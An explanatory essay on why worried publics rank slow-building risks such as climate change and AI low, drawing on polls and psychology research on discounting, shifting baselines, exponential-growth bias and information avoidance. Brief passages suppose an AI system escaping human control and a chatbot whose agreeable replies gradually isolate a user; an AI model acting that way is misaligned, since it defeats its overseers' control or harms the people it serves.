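# Why public attention to slow-building risks such as climate change and AI is weak, and how far news selection explains it

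## What weak attention to a slow-building risk means

A slow-building risk is a danger whose harm accumulates without a single, dated event to mark its arrival. Climate change is the standard case, and some researchers now describe part of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) this way. In decades of polling on such risks, many people have said the danger worries them, but almost nobody has ranked it as their top concern.

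Many Americans worry about global warming, but few voters rank it as their most important issue. In April 2026 the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication interviewed 1,068 US adults for their long-running survey, *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Of those adults, 66% said they were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29% who were very worried. In the November 2025 edition, 1% of the 990 registered voters surveyed chose global warming as the issue that mattered most to their vote.

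The two questions measure different things, so a person can answer both honestly. Some of the stated worry may still be insincere, since saying "somewhat worried" to a pollster commits a person to nothing.

### Concern, attention, priority and policy support

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about an issue by name. Naming the issue matters because it brings the subject to the respondent's mind. The level of concern also depends on the answer options. *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 44% of US adults worried "a great deal" about global warming. A month later, 29% called themselves "very worried". The different answer options probably explain much of the gap, since public concern is unlikely to have fallen that far in a few weeks.

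Attention is the time people and media give to an issue. Researchers measure it by counting news stories, searches or posts, or by asking people what they recall hearing. In the April 2026 survey, 39% of adults said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a month, and 17% said they heard people they knew talk about it that often. About seven in ten said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Recall is a rough measure of attention, and what people hear depends on what outlets choose to run as well as on their own interests.

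Priority, which political scientists usually call salience, is how high people rank an issue against others. The best-known measure is an open-ended question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s and that Gallup (2026) still asks: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer without a list of issues to prompt them.

Policy support is agreement with a proposed measure when a pollster describes it. In the spring 2026 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* on politics and policy, 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. People can support a policy while paying almost no attention to it. In November 2025, only 2% of voters had heard at least a moderate amount about the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a Republican proposal to charge importers for the carbon pollution behind their goods. After reading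 a short description, 78% were in favour.

A nurse might tell a pollster that she is very worried about climate change and would support limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but name the price of housing as the country's most important problem. She might also not have opened an article about the climate all month. She would score high on concern and policy support and low on priority and attention, without contradicting herself.

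People like her seem to be common. The gap between the two national averages could in principle arise because some people worry about the issue and others rank it low, so it helps to look at individuals. Crawley, Coffé and Chapman (2019) surveyed 787 people in the United Kingdom for *Public opinion on climate change*. They found five groups, using a statistical method that sorts respondents by their pattern of answers. Members of the two largest groups believed strongly that climate change was happening, but either gave the issue low salience or were wary of government action.

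### How far the question makes the answer

Global warming's low priority in polls is partly a result of how pollsters ask the question. In November 2025, 49% of registered voters wanted the president and Congress to give global warming high or very high priority, and 35% said it would be "very important" to their vote. Both questions let people call every issue important. The survey then showed voters the issues they had rated highest and asked them to choose one, and 1% chose global warming. With 25 issues on the list, the average share could only be 4%, so most issues were likely to get a low figure. Global warming still fell below that average and ranked 17th.

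There are measures between these extremes. *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy* describes a survey in which participants rated 19 policy issues from 1 ("should not be done") to 4 ("top priority"). The researchers then calculated, for each person:

z = (rating of climate policy − mean of that person's ratings) ÷ standard deviation of that person's ratings

If the nurse gives climate policy a 3, and her ratings have an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, her score for climate policy is −0.8. She considers it important, but less important than most other things. The formula corrects for people who rate everything highly, without making them choose only one answer.

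The time frame matters even more than the format. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned each of 906 US adults one of four versions of Gallup's question. Because the assignment was random, the wording probably caused the differences in the answers.

| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
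| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later gave much the same result, 2% for the first wording and 21% for the last. The last row should not be read as the public's true ranking, though. Respondents were told to imagine that nobody acts, so their answers reflect how bad they think an unchecked problem would get rather than what they want a government to do this year. In the telephone survey, 76% also wanted Washington to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into future problems, but the question included no cost or competing use for the money. The experiment does rule out the idea that people name the economy because they cannot think of a long-term danger.

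British flood victims show a similar split between present and future concern. *Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses* reports a survey of 162 people whose area had flooded and a national sample of 975 without that experience. Respondents named the three most important issues facing the country today and over the next 20 years. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they named climate change for today, but the odds of naming it for the next 20 years were 70% higher among the flooded group.

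Answers to "most important" questions are also hard to interpret because an issue can drop down the list when something else gets worse. Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue", and found that both mostly track how badly things are going in an area. Between 2020 and 2024, a period that included war in Ukraine and high inflation, climate fell to fourth place among Europeans' priorities in Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, cautioned that this need not mean people had stopped caring. No measure of issue importance has won general acceptance, as the political science site Good Authority points out, so any claim that the public "does not care" about a risk should come with the survey question it is based on.

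### The creeping crisis

Crisis researchers call a danger of this kind a "creeping crisis". Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) wrote about the idea in *Hiding in Plain Sight* as COVID-19 was spreading. They contrasted it with the fast-burning crisis, which has a clear beginning and end, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Climate change meets every element of their definition of a creeping crisis.

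A creeping crisis begins with a threat to a society's widely shared values or to systems that sustain life. The threat develops over a long time and across places, as when greenhouse gases build up through emissions that each seem minor. It often develops unevenly and can stall, reverse or suddenly speed up.

Precursor events foreshadow the larger harm from a slow-building risk. For climate change, Boin and colleagues list strangely warm summers, forest fires in Sweden and submerged islands in the Indian Ocean. Each looks like a local problem with a local remedy, and dealing with it well can weaken attention to the underlying cause, which remains after the local problem is solved.

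Attention to a risk varies over time and between groups. Citizens may worry about it while politicians focus on other issues, or the reverse. Dutch experts had warned about organised crime for years, but it had not become a political priority. In September 2019 a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer who represented a witness against a gang leader. The next day politicians were calling for a comprehensive response, although the underlying danger had not changed overnight.

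Finally, authorities respond only partially or too little. (The published definition has "impartially", evidently a slip for "partially".) On climate, Crawley and colleagues judged in 2019 that almost no party to the Paris agreement was on course to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well under 2°C.

Boin and colleagues distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads, which everybody already recognises. A creeping crisis is newer and more uncertain, and it could still mobilise a whole society.

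The definition of a creeping crisis is useful for spotting cases, but it makes weak attention harder to explain because it includes weak attention. If a danger counts as a creeping crisis only while people neglect it, then people neglect creeping crises by definition. The plainer term "slow-building risk" avoids this circularity. It specifies that the harm is gradual but leaves open how much attention the danger gets, so that attention can be measured.

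### Whether AI is a slow-building risk

What weak attention to AI risk means depends on which danger one has in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" view, the catastrophe is abrupt, for instance when a system far more capable than people escapes their control. On the "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this second path to the build-up of greenhouse gases and illustrates it with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse. This thought experiment shows that such a path is conceivable but does not estimate its probability.

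Harm can also accumulate on a much smaller scale, in one person's conversations with a chatbot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many sessions the chatbot may make it harder for the user to see things differently. No single reply can be identified as the harmful one. If the user becomes more isolated, it is also hard to tell whether their chatbot use is a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. And an average across all users can hide a group who are doing badly. Such a harm would fit the definition of a slow-building risk.

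A decisive AI catastrophe doesn't fit the description of a slow-building risk well, because it would happen on a particular date. It is also easy to picture, and Li and colleagues argue in a position paper that such vivid scenarios draw public attention away from accumulative harms, though they don't measure attention. If they are right, the public pays less attention to accumulative harms, the AI danger that most resembles climate change, than to a decisive catastrophe.

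Climate change and AI also differ in speed, since the climate warms over decades whereas AI systems change noticeably within months. Boin and colleagues allow for this, since in their account a crisis "may come creeping and burn fast". The label can therefore still apply to AI, but a concept that admits any pace excludes very little. New AI models also have release dates, so AI produces a steady run of dated events even where its harms do not.

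AI therefore seems best described as a slow-building risk where its harms build up through many small incidents. A sudden loss of control resembles these harms in that there is no disaster to react to before it happens. In that respect it is closer to a pandemic that experts have predicted for years than to a warming climate, and findings about climate opinion apply to it less reliably.

We also cannot assume that AI ranks low with the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These voters were agreeing with a pollster's statement rather than ranking issues, so the result is closer to a measure of concern or policy support. By late 2026 AI was a prominent public issue, but that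 does not mean the public ranked it high.

### What an explanation has to account for

Many human failings could plausibly explain why people neglect a distant danger, but a good explanation should also account for why they neglect some risks more than others. In the November 2025 survey, voters most often put protecting democracy (18%) and the cost of living (16%) first. Both problems develop gradually. People notice prices rising month by month, for example, so gradual onset alone cannot explain why climate change ranks near the bottom of the list.

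The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least monthly fell from a peak of 57% in 2021–22 to 39% in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who told Gallup they worry a great deal about it barely changed, from 46% in 2020 to 44% in 2026. A fixed mental bias might help to explain why attention was modest to begin with, but it cannot explain the drop, because human psychology did not change in those few years. The explanation must include something that varies, such as news coverage, competing problems or the behaviour of politicians.

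Ignorance and denial don't explain well the gap between people's concern about a risk and the priority they give it, because they would lower both. Liberal Democrats are the clearest evidence. In November 2025, 86% of them wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, and 65% called it very important to their vote, but only 3% named it as their most important issue.

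## How people judge dangers that grow gradually

Psychologists have several explanations for why a gradual danger makes a weaker impression than a sudden one. People judge risks partly by the examples they remember and by how frightening the risks feel. They also give less weight to later harm, get used to slow change and underestimate growth that compounds. There is good evidence for all of these tendencies, but it is harder to tell whether they explain the low priority of climate change, because most of the experiments measured guesses, bets or ratings rather than what people want a government to do first.

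### Examples that come to mind

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes an instance memorable.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a series of experiments with 877 participants. In one, they asked whether certain letters, including K, appear more often at the start of an English word or in third position. Most participants chose the start, although K is more common in third position. Words that start with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to recall than words with K in third position, such as "lake". In another experiment, participants heard a list of men's and women's names in which one sex had slightly fewer names but more famous ones.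 Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

People can easily recall a flood, as they can a famous name, but a rise in average temperature offers no single event to recall. Climate change also produces heatwaves and fires, which people do remember. If people rely on availability, their views on climate change should shift with the weather, and to some extent they do. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) cites many studies that link belief in global warming to unusual local temperatures. People apparently substitute their own experience for global data.

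The availability heuristic helps explain why people underestimate a danger, but it is less useful for explaining why they give low priority to one that already worries them. The heuristic concerns how common or likely people think something is, and a voter can know that floods are common and still rank housing costs first.

### Feelings and experience

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people respond to danger with both reasoning and emotion, and that they often act on emotion when the two conflict. Their review of earlier research suggested that fear depends much less on a danger's probability than on how vivid and near it is.

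Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) showed this insensitivity to probability with hypothetical payments. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median payments were $7 and $10. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the payment by less than half. People may respond to slow-building risks in the opposite way, accepting that the harm is nearly certain but feeling little dread.

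Weber (2006) applied this reasoning to global warming. Most people learn about it from descriptions, such as charts and expert reports, which rarely frighten anyone. Personal experience is more persuasive but often leaves out the worst outcomes. An earlier experiment by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) showed how this can affect choices. Participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. When participants read a description of the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% when they had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes.

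The second group mostly tried the gamble too few times to learn about the large loss. A person who tries it seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. Similarly, someone who lives for 30 years in a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance of never being flooded, and could sincerely report that the street is safe.

People who suffer a disaster should then become much more concerned. The British flood survey supports this only in part, since being flooded apparently changed what people expected in the coming decades more than which problems they wanted dealt with first.

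### Harm that comes later

People usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today, which economists call discounting. The standard formula is exponential:

V = L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

If a person discounts future losses at a yearly rate r, a loss L that is t years away has a present weight of V = L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ. This weight depends heavily on the rate. At 5%, a loss of 100 in 50 years has a weight of 100 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰, or about 8.7, while at 1% its weight is about 61.

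Psychologists often find that a hyperbolic formula describes people's choices better:

V = L ÷ (1 + kt)

The constant k measures impatience. With k = 0.05, a loss of 100 that happens 50 years from now has a weight of 100 ÷ 3.5, or about 28.6.

| Years until a loss of 100 | Weight now, exponential (r = 5%) | Weight now, hyperbolic (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
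| 50 | 8.7 | 28.6 |

Hyperbolic discounting explains procrastination, but it does not explain neglect of the distant future, which popular accounts sometimes blame on it. Someone who discounts hyperbolically gives distant harm more weight than an exponential discounter who is equally impatient about the coming year.

In a hypothetical town, residents discount hyperbolically with k = 0.25 and can spend 10 now to prevent a loss of 100 in 50 years. They decline, because the loss has a weight of only 7.4 today. If the council asks them to commit to spending the 10 in five years, they agree, because that cost has a weight of only 4.4 today. Five years later, the cost has its full weight of 10 again, while the loss, now 45 years away, has a weight of 8.2, so they decline again. Without a binding commitment, they will keep declining until the loss is less than 36 years away. Exponential discounters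 would not agree in advance to a payment that they would refuse when it came due.

The rates at which people actually discount the future can be far steeper over short periods. Thaler (1981) asked people how much money they would need later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But Thaler asked about gains, and climate change is a loss. Hardisty and Weber (2009) found that people discounted losses less than gains, both for money and for environmental outcomes.

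The town behaves like a public that favours climate policy but never puts it first. Its behaviour also fits the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, in which far more people named global warming when asked about the future. But neither pattern shows that discounting is the cause. Someone who puts the cost of living first may think it is the worse problem this year. Discounting isn't always an error either, since a person who expects to be richer later has a reason to delay some costs.

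### Whether climate change feels far away

Discounting applies only to harm that people expect in the future. A popular, broader explanation of climate apathy is that people see the problem as psychologically distant: much later, in remote places and affecting other people. If so, campaigns should make it feel closer, for instance by showing local damage.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the literature and found little support for this account. In opinion polls, most people said that climate change was already happening and close by. Those who saw it as more distant were not necessarily less likely to act, and making it seem closer did not reliably increase action. The mistaken belief that others see climate change as remote may itself do some harm. Van Valkengoed told Grist, a climate news site, that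 this belief could help explain why people underestimate how concerned others are.

The polls are consistent with a weaker claim, because a person can agree that climate change has begun without expecting it to hurt her family this year. "Happening now" can mean anything from a warm autumn to a burnt house. But if distance were the main obstacle, reducing it should produce action fairly consistently, and according to the review it doesn't. Distance therefore seems a poor explanation for why people who are already worried don't give the issue priority. Some may instead doubt that anything they do would help.

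### How unusual weather becomes normal

People judge today's weather against what they have come to expect. If their expectations adjust as the climate changes, each year will seem nearly normal no matter how far the long-term average has moved. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

Moore and colleagues measured how fast the baseline shifts, using 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets containing weather words in each county each week and compared the counts with how far the temperature differed from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

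People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the novelty wore off. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first. In counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Comment on unusual heat in humid weather faded even faster, though the estimate is less precise. Overall, people seemed to treat the weather of two to eight years earlier as normal:

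baseline = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is the temperature two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago and so on, and the weights (w) add up to 1. Weather from two to four years earlier counted most.

A shifting baseline could hide a large change. Suppose a place warms by 0.04°C every year and its residents judge what is normal by the weather of, on average, four years ago. Each year will seem only 0.16°C warmer than normal, even the fiftieth, when the place has warmed by 2°C. Moore and colleagues made a similar calculation for the United States, using climate projections that assume high emissions. Measured against the shifting baseline, temperatures stayed only slightly above normal throughout the century, and on average 26% of years would seem cooler than normal.

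People might have stopped remarking on the new conditions because they had gotten used to them. To check, the researchers measured mood by the balance of positive and negative language in tweets that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, so people had not gotten used to them.

The tweets are stronger evidence about attention than most laboratory work, because they record what millions of people chose to talk about. However, they are about the weather rather than climate change, and Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public. News coverage could also partly explain why people commented less on unusual temperatures. Media organisations sent less than 5% of a sample of the tweets, but editors may have lost interest in the subject and given everyone else less reason to comment. The results also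 don't necessarily apply to floods, storms and wildfires, which may stay remarkable for longer than a change in average temperature.

### Lakes that stop freezing

Gradual change might be easier to notice when it is presented as a series of distinct outcomes. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 799 Americans recruited online. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, so that both showed an equally strong trend over time.

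Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake graph averaged 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.40. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People who saw only the lake graph even thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did (7.3 against 6.6).

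The result held in a second experiment, in which 247 people saw records from one of five real lakes. The averages were 7.8 for freezing and 6.7 for temperature (d = 0.49). The result also held for another group of 301 when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperature data, so participants had not simply failed to see that the temperature was rising.

Liu and colleagues suspected that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. In a third experiment, they asked 398 people whether the data departed sharply from the usual pattern at some point. The underlying rate of change was constant, so neither graph had a real break. Yet 73% of those who saw the lake data reported one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who reported a break also rated the impact of climate change higher (7.6 versus 6.7). This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't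 randomly assign people to see a break.

The illusion doesn't require careless reasoning. The researchers built a statistical model that calculates, for each year, how probable it is that the pattern changed then:

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

The model starts by assigning every year the same probability of a change. It can account for a slow rise in temperature as ordinary variation around an average. A record of frozen and unfrozen winters has no separate measure of spread, so when unfrozen winters become more frequent, the model tends to infer that the odds of freezing changed at some point. It therefore identified particular years more sharply in the lake data, as the participants had.

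Emotion may also contribute to the effect. An unfrozen lake means no skating, so the lake graph may be more upsetting as well as simpler to read. In a further experiment with 200 people, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with labels for temperatures below and above 29°F. The more emotional original labels made little difference when the trend was clear, but they mattered when it was unclear.

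Participants spent about two minutes on the task, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted or ask anyone to rank climate change against other issues. The gradual format lowered impact ratings by about one point on a ten-point scale, but people who saw gradual temperatures still gave an average rating of 6.6, so the format can hardly have left them indifferent. The finding is useful for designing graphs, but an effect of this size on perceived impact is unlikely to explain why only 1% of voters put global warming first.

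### Growth that compounds

People badly underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a made-up pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to guess its value five years later. Most people guessed far below 22,000, which is roughly what the index would reach if it kept growing at the same rate.

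Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the earlier results with a formula. If the true series is y = eᵇˣ, people answer as though it were:

y = α · e^(βbx)

α was about 1, so people started from roughly the right place, but β was typically below 0.2, so their guesses reflected less than a fifth of the true exponent. Showing them more of the series didn't help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that errors were considerably smaller when they presented the same kind of process as a decreasing quantity. In the versions that used numbers rather than graphs, about a quarter of participants extrapolated correctly.

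This bias matters more for AI than for climate change, because global temperature has not been doubling. The clearest AI example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that length by the time a human expert needs for the task. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

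A year contains 3.33 periods of 3.6 months, so a time horizon that doubles in each period grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about ten. Someone who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line will expect the same amount to be added every 3.6 months. After a year, that gives 1 + 3.33, or about four times the starting value. A person with a β of 0.2 would expect even less.

| Time from now | Doubling continues | Straight line from the first doubling | One-fifth of the exponent (β = 0.2) |
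|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 7.7 times | 2.5 times |

The last column is only an illustration, because its β comes from 1970s experiments with other series. The gap between the other two columns is more instructive. It's modest after a year and enormous after two, so someone who assumes linear growth could feel fairly well informed until quite late.

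The estimated doubling time looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The estimate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons of individual models were less certain. This does not show that the trend will continue, and a tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the capability or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

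People who understand exponential growth can also guess too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model was then at about five hours. By March a newer one had reached about 12, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Cotra had started from an exponential trend and raised the estimate in case growth was speeding up, so the difficulty was uncertainty about the rate of growth rather than straight-line thinking. By November METR was reporting up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, not far from the original guess.

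Exponential growth bias is therefore a plausible reason for the public to be surprised by AI, but it's less clear that the bias makes people inattentive. Few people follow time horizons, and someone who underestimates next year's models may still be alarmed by this year's. No experiment described here tested whether correcting the bias makes people give AI risk higher priority.

### From the laboratory to countries and decades

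A tendency that everyone shares can help explain why people in one country care more than people in another only if their circumstances differ. For example, two counties with the same long-term warming may have had different weather in the past few years, and their residents would then have different ideas of normal. Moore and colleagues found that differences in belief in climate change between counties were related to how temperatures compared with this shifting baseline, even after accounting for warming since the 1980s and for differences between states. They called these results initial.

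People may also differ in how heavily they discount the future. Falk and colleagues (2018) measured patience among 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that people in richer countries tended to be more patient. Yet when Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries, the share willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming was generally lower in richer countries. Discounting therefore can't be the main reason for weak support for climate action, because people in richer countries would then be more willing to pay for it. Patience could still have some effect that other differences between countries, such as exposure to heat, are masking.

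Most of the evidence is also poorly suited to such comparisons. The lake experiments and the tweets come only from the United States, and nobody knows how to convert a one-point difference in a two-minute experiment into a share of voters, let alone a change over 20 years.

The response to ozone depletion is hard to explain if fixed human biases make people neglect gradual dangers. The damage built up over decades, most people could not see it, and the worst harm lay in the future. Yet in 1987, two years after British scientists reported severe springtime losses over Antarctica, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. People then were presumably no better at judging gradual danger than people are now. But the idea of a "hole" gave them something definite to picture, somewhat as a lake that fails to freeze does, and industry could replace the chemicals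 far more easily than the world can replace fossil fuels.

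## Why people turn away from risks they feel unable to change

Few people see a remedy for climate change or AI that is as practical as the one for ozone depletion, and fewer see one that depends on their own actions. This could lead even worried people to stop following these risks. They may decide that learning about a problem they can't change isn't worth the effort, which economists call rational ignorance. They may also avoid learning about it because it upsets them, which researchers call information avoidance.

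The two explanations differ on what people do when information takes no effort to get. If a report on melting glaciers is on in a waiting room, someone who is only saving effort will still watch it, while someone who is protecting their feelings will look at their phone.

### When learning more isn't worth the effort

The American economist Anthony Downs set out the case for rational ignorance in 1957. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that political information usually costs citizens more than it returns to them. A voter has no selfish reason to study an issue if:

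p × B < C

Here p is the chance that her vote changes the outcome, B is what she gains if it does, and C is the cost of informing herself. Suppose p is one in 100 million and the better outcome is worth $1 million to her. Then p × B is one cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she should spend less than two seconds on the subject.

Downs published a book on the same theme that year. The economics blogger DBx (2017) reproduced a passage in which Downs describes a single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". A voter enjoys the benefits of good government if everyone else is well informed, even if she isn't, and she can't supply those benefits alone if everyone else is badly informed. Each voter therefore has a reason to leave the work of becoming informed to others, and the whole electorate ends up knowing little.

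Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan replied in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that many people vote for what they think is good for the country, so B, the benefit of the better outcome, includes the benefits to everyone. If that outcome is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, B is $34 billion. With a 1 in 100 million chance (p) that one vote decides the election, p × B is $340. A voter who cares about a stranger one-tenth as much as about herself would value the right vote at about $34. The size of the country doesn't change this result much, because a larger electorate lowers p but raises the number of people who benefit.

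This reply is a better argument for voting than for studying the issues. An evening of reading helps only if it improves the vote. If it makes our voter 5 percentage points more likely to choose the right candidate, it is worth 5% of $34, or $1.70. That is a poor reason to spend the evening on climate policy, though she still has a decent reason to vote. The arithmetic also implies that unselfish voters should follow global dangers more closely than national ones, because there are about 24 times as many beneficiaries when everyone on Earth is counted. The polls give little sign that voters reason this way.

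Rational ignorance fits some of the polling well. For example, hardly any voters had heard much about the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, though most supported it once they had read a description. Voters can be unaware of a bill without being afraid of the problem or indifferent to it, since few people study bills they can't vote on.

This argument is less useful for explaining why people put the cost of living above the climate, because one vote has no more influence on inflation than on global temperature. But a shopper who follows prices can save money by switching supermarkets, regardless of how anyone else votes. Information about the climate seldom has such a private use, except for someone buying a house near the sea. Information about AI is increasingly useful in this way, for instance to a student choosing a career.

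### When people would rather not know

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed research on people who prefer not to know something. They counted a person as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if it were free. This definition excludes people who skip information only to save effort.

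Some of the best evidence comes from investors. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors checked their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. They called this the ostrich effect, a term other economists had introduced. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) later found that daily log-ins to online investment accounts fell by 9.5% after market declines.

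Logging in takes the same few seconds on a bad day as on a good one, so the effort involved can't explain why investors log in less on bad days. They may partly be seeking pleasure after a rise rather than avoiding pain after a fall, but either way they are managing their feelings. The effect is modest, since most log-ins continued even though the news was bad and investors could do nothing about the market.

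In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) reported five studies with 511 adults in the United States and Canada. In one, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complex description of the economy. Those who read the complex version felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy and had less desire to learn about it. Shepherd and Kay proposed that people who can't understand a problem come to depend on the authorities, so they trust them more and then avoid information that might disturb that trust. In another study, people who felt that they knew little about oil supplies were more reluctant to learn about them when a shortage seemed imminent.

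Those results are surprising because information should be more valuable when a problem is urgent. But the samples were small, and people saying they don't want to read more is weaker evidence than months of log-in records.

For *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–01 in a Norwegian town she called Bygdaby, studying how people avoid the subject of climate change in everyday life. The first snow came about two months late, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. The residents noticed, and many mentioned climate change in small talk, but they rarely discussed it as a political problem or did anything about it. In interviews they described fear, guilt and helplessness. Norgaard concluded that they collectively kept these feelings at a distance by following local customs about what to talk about and where.

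The people of Bygdaby had seen the kind of change that impressed participants in the lake experiments, yet they still avoided the subject. This is evidence against the idea that making the harm more visible would be enough to make people respond. It is less clear how much helplessness contributed. Norway sells oil and gas, which gives its citizens an unusual reason for guilt that could also explain the avoidance, and Norgaard did not compare Bygdaby with a similar town where people felt more capable.

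People can also avoid a subject they are able to influence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took years to accept that the technology might be dangerous. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, quotes an interview in which Bengio said, "I didn't want to think too much about it." He explained that it is hard on one's ego to accept that decades of work may endanger humanity. Few people were better placed to act on the danger, so powerlessness can't have been the reason he avoided the subject.

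### Fear and the means to respond

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to specify when fear makes people act and when it makes them turn away. Witte (1992) called the result the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. A homeowner who receives a leaflet about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer, would go through it as follows:

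1. She appraises the threat. She asks herself how serious lung cancer is and how likely it is that her own house has radon. If either the harm or her own exposure seems trivial, she throws the leaflet away and feels no fear.

2. If the threat seems both serious and likely, she becomes afraid and appraises her efficacy. She considers whether a ventilation system would remove the gas (response efficacy) and whether she could afford one and get it installed (self-efficacy).

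3. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger, perhaps by ordering a test. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may decide that the risk is exaggerated, avoid the subject or resent whoever sent the leaflet.

In Witte's account, people become defensive instead of acting when the threat they perceive outgrows their belief that they can do something effective about it. A more frightening warning can therefore make them less likely to act. Climate change looks like a hard case under this model. Someone may believe that cutting the world's emissions would work but know that she can't cut them herself, so alarming news should make her defensive.

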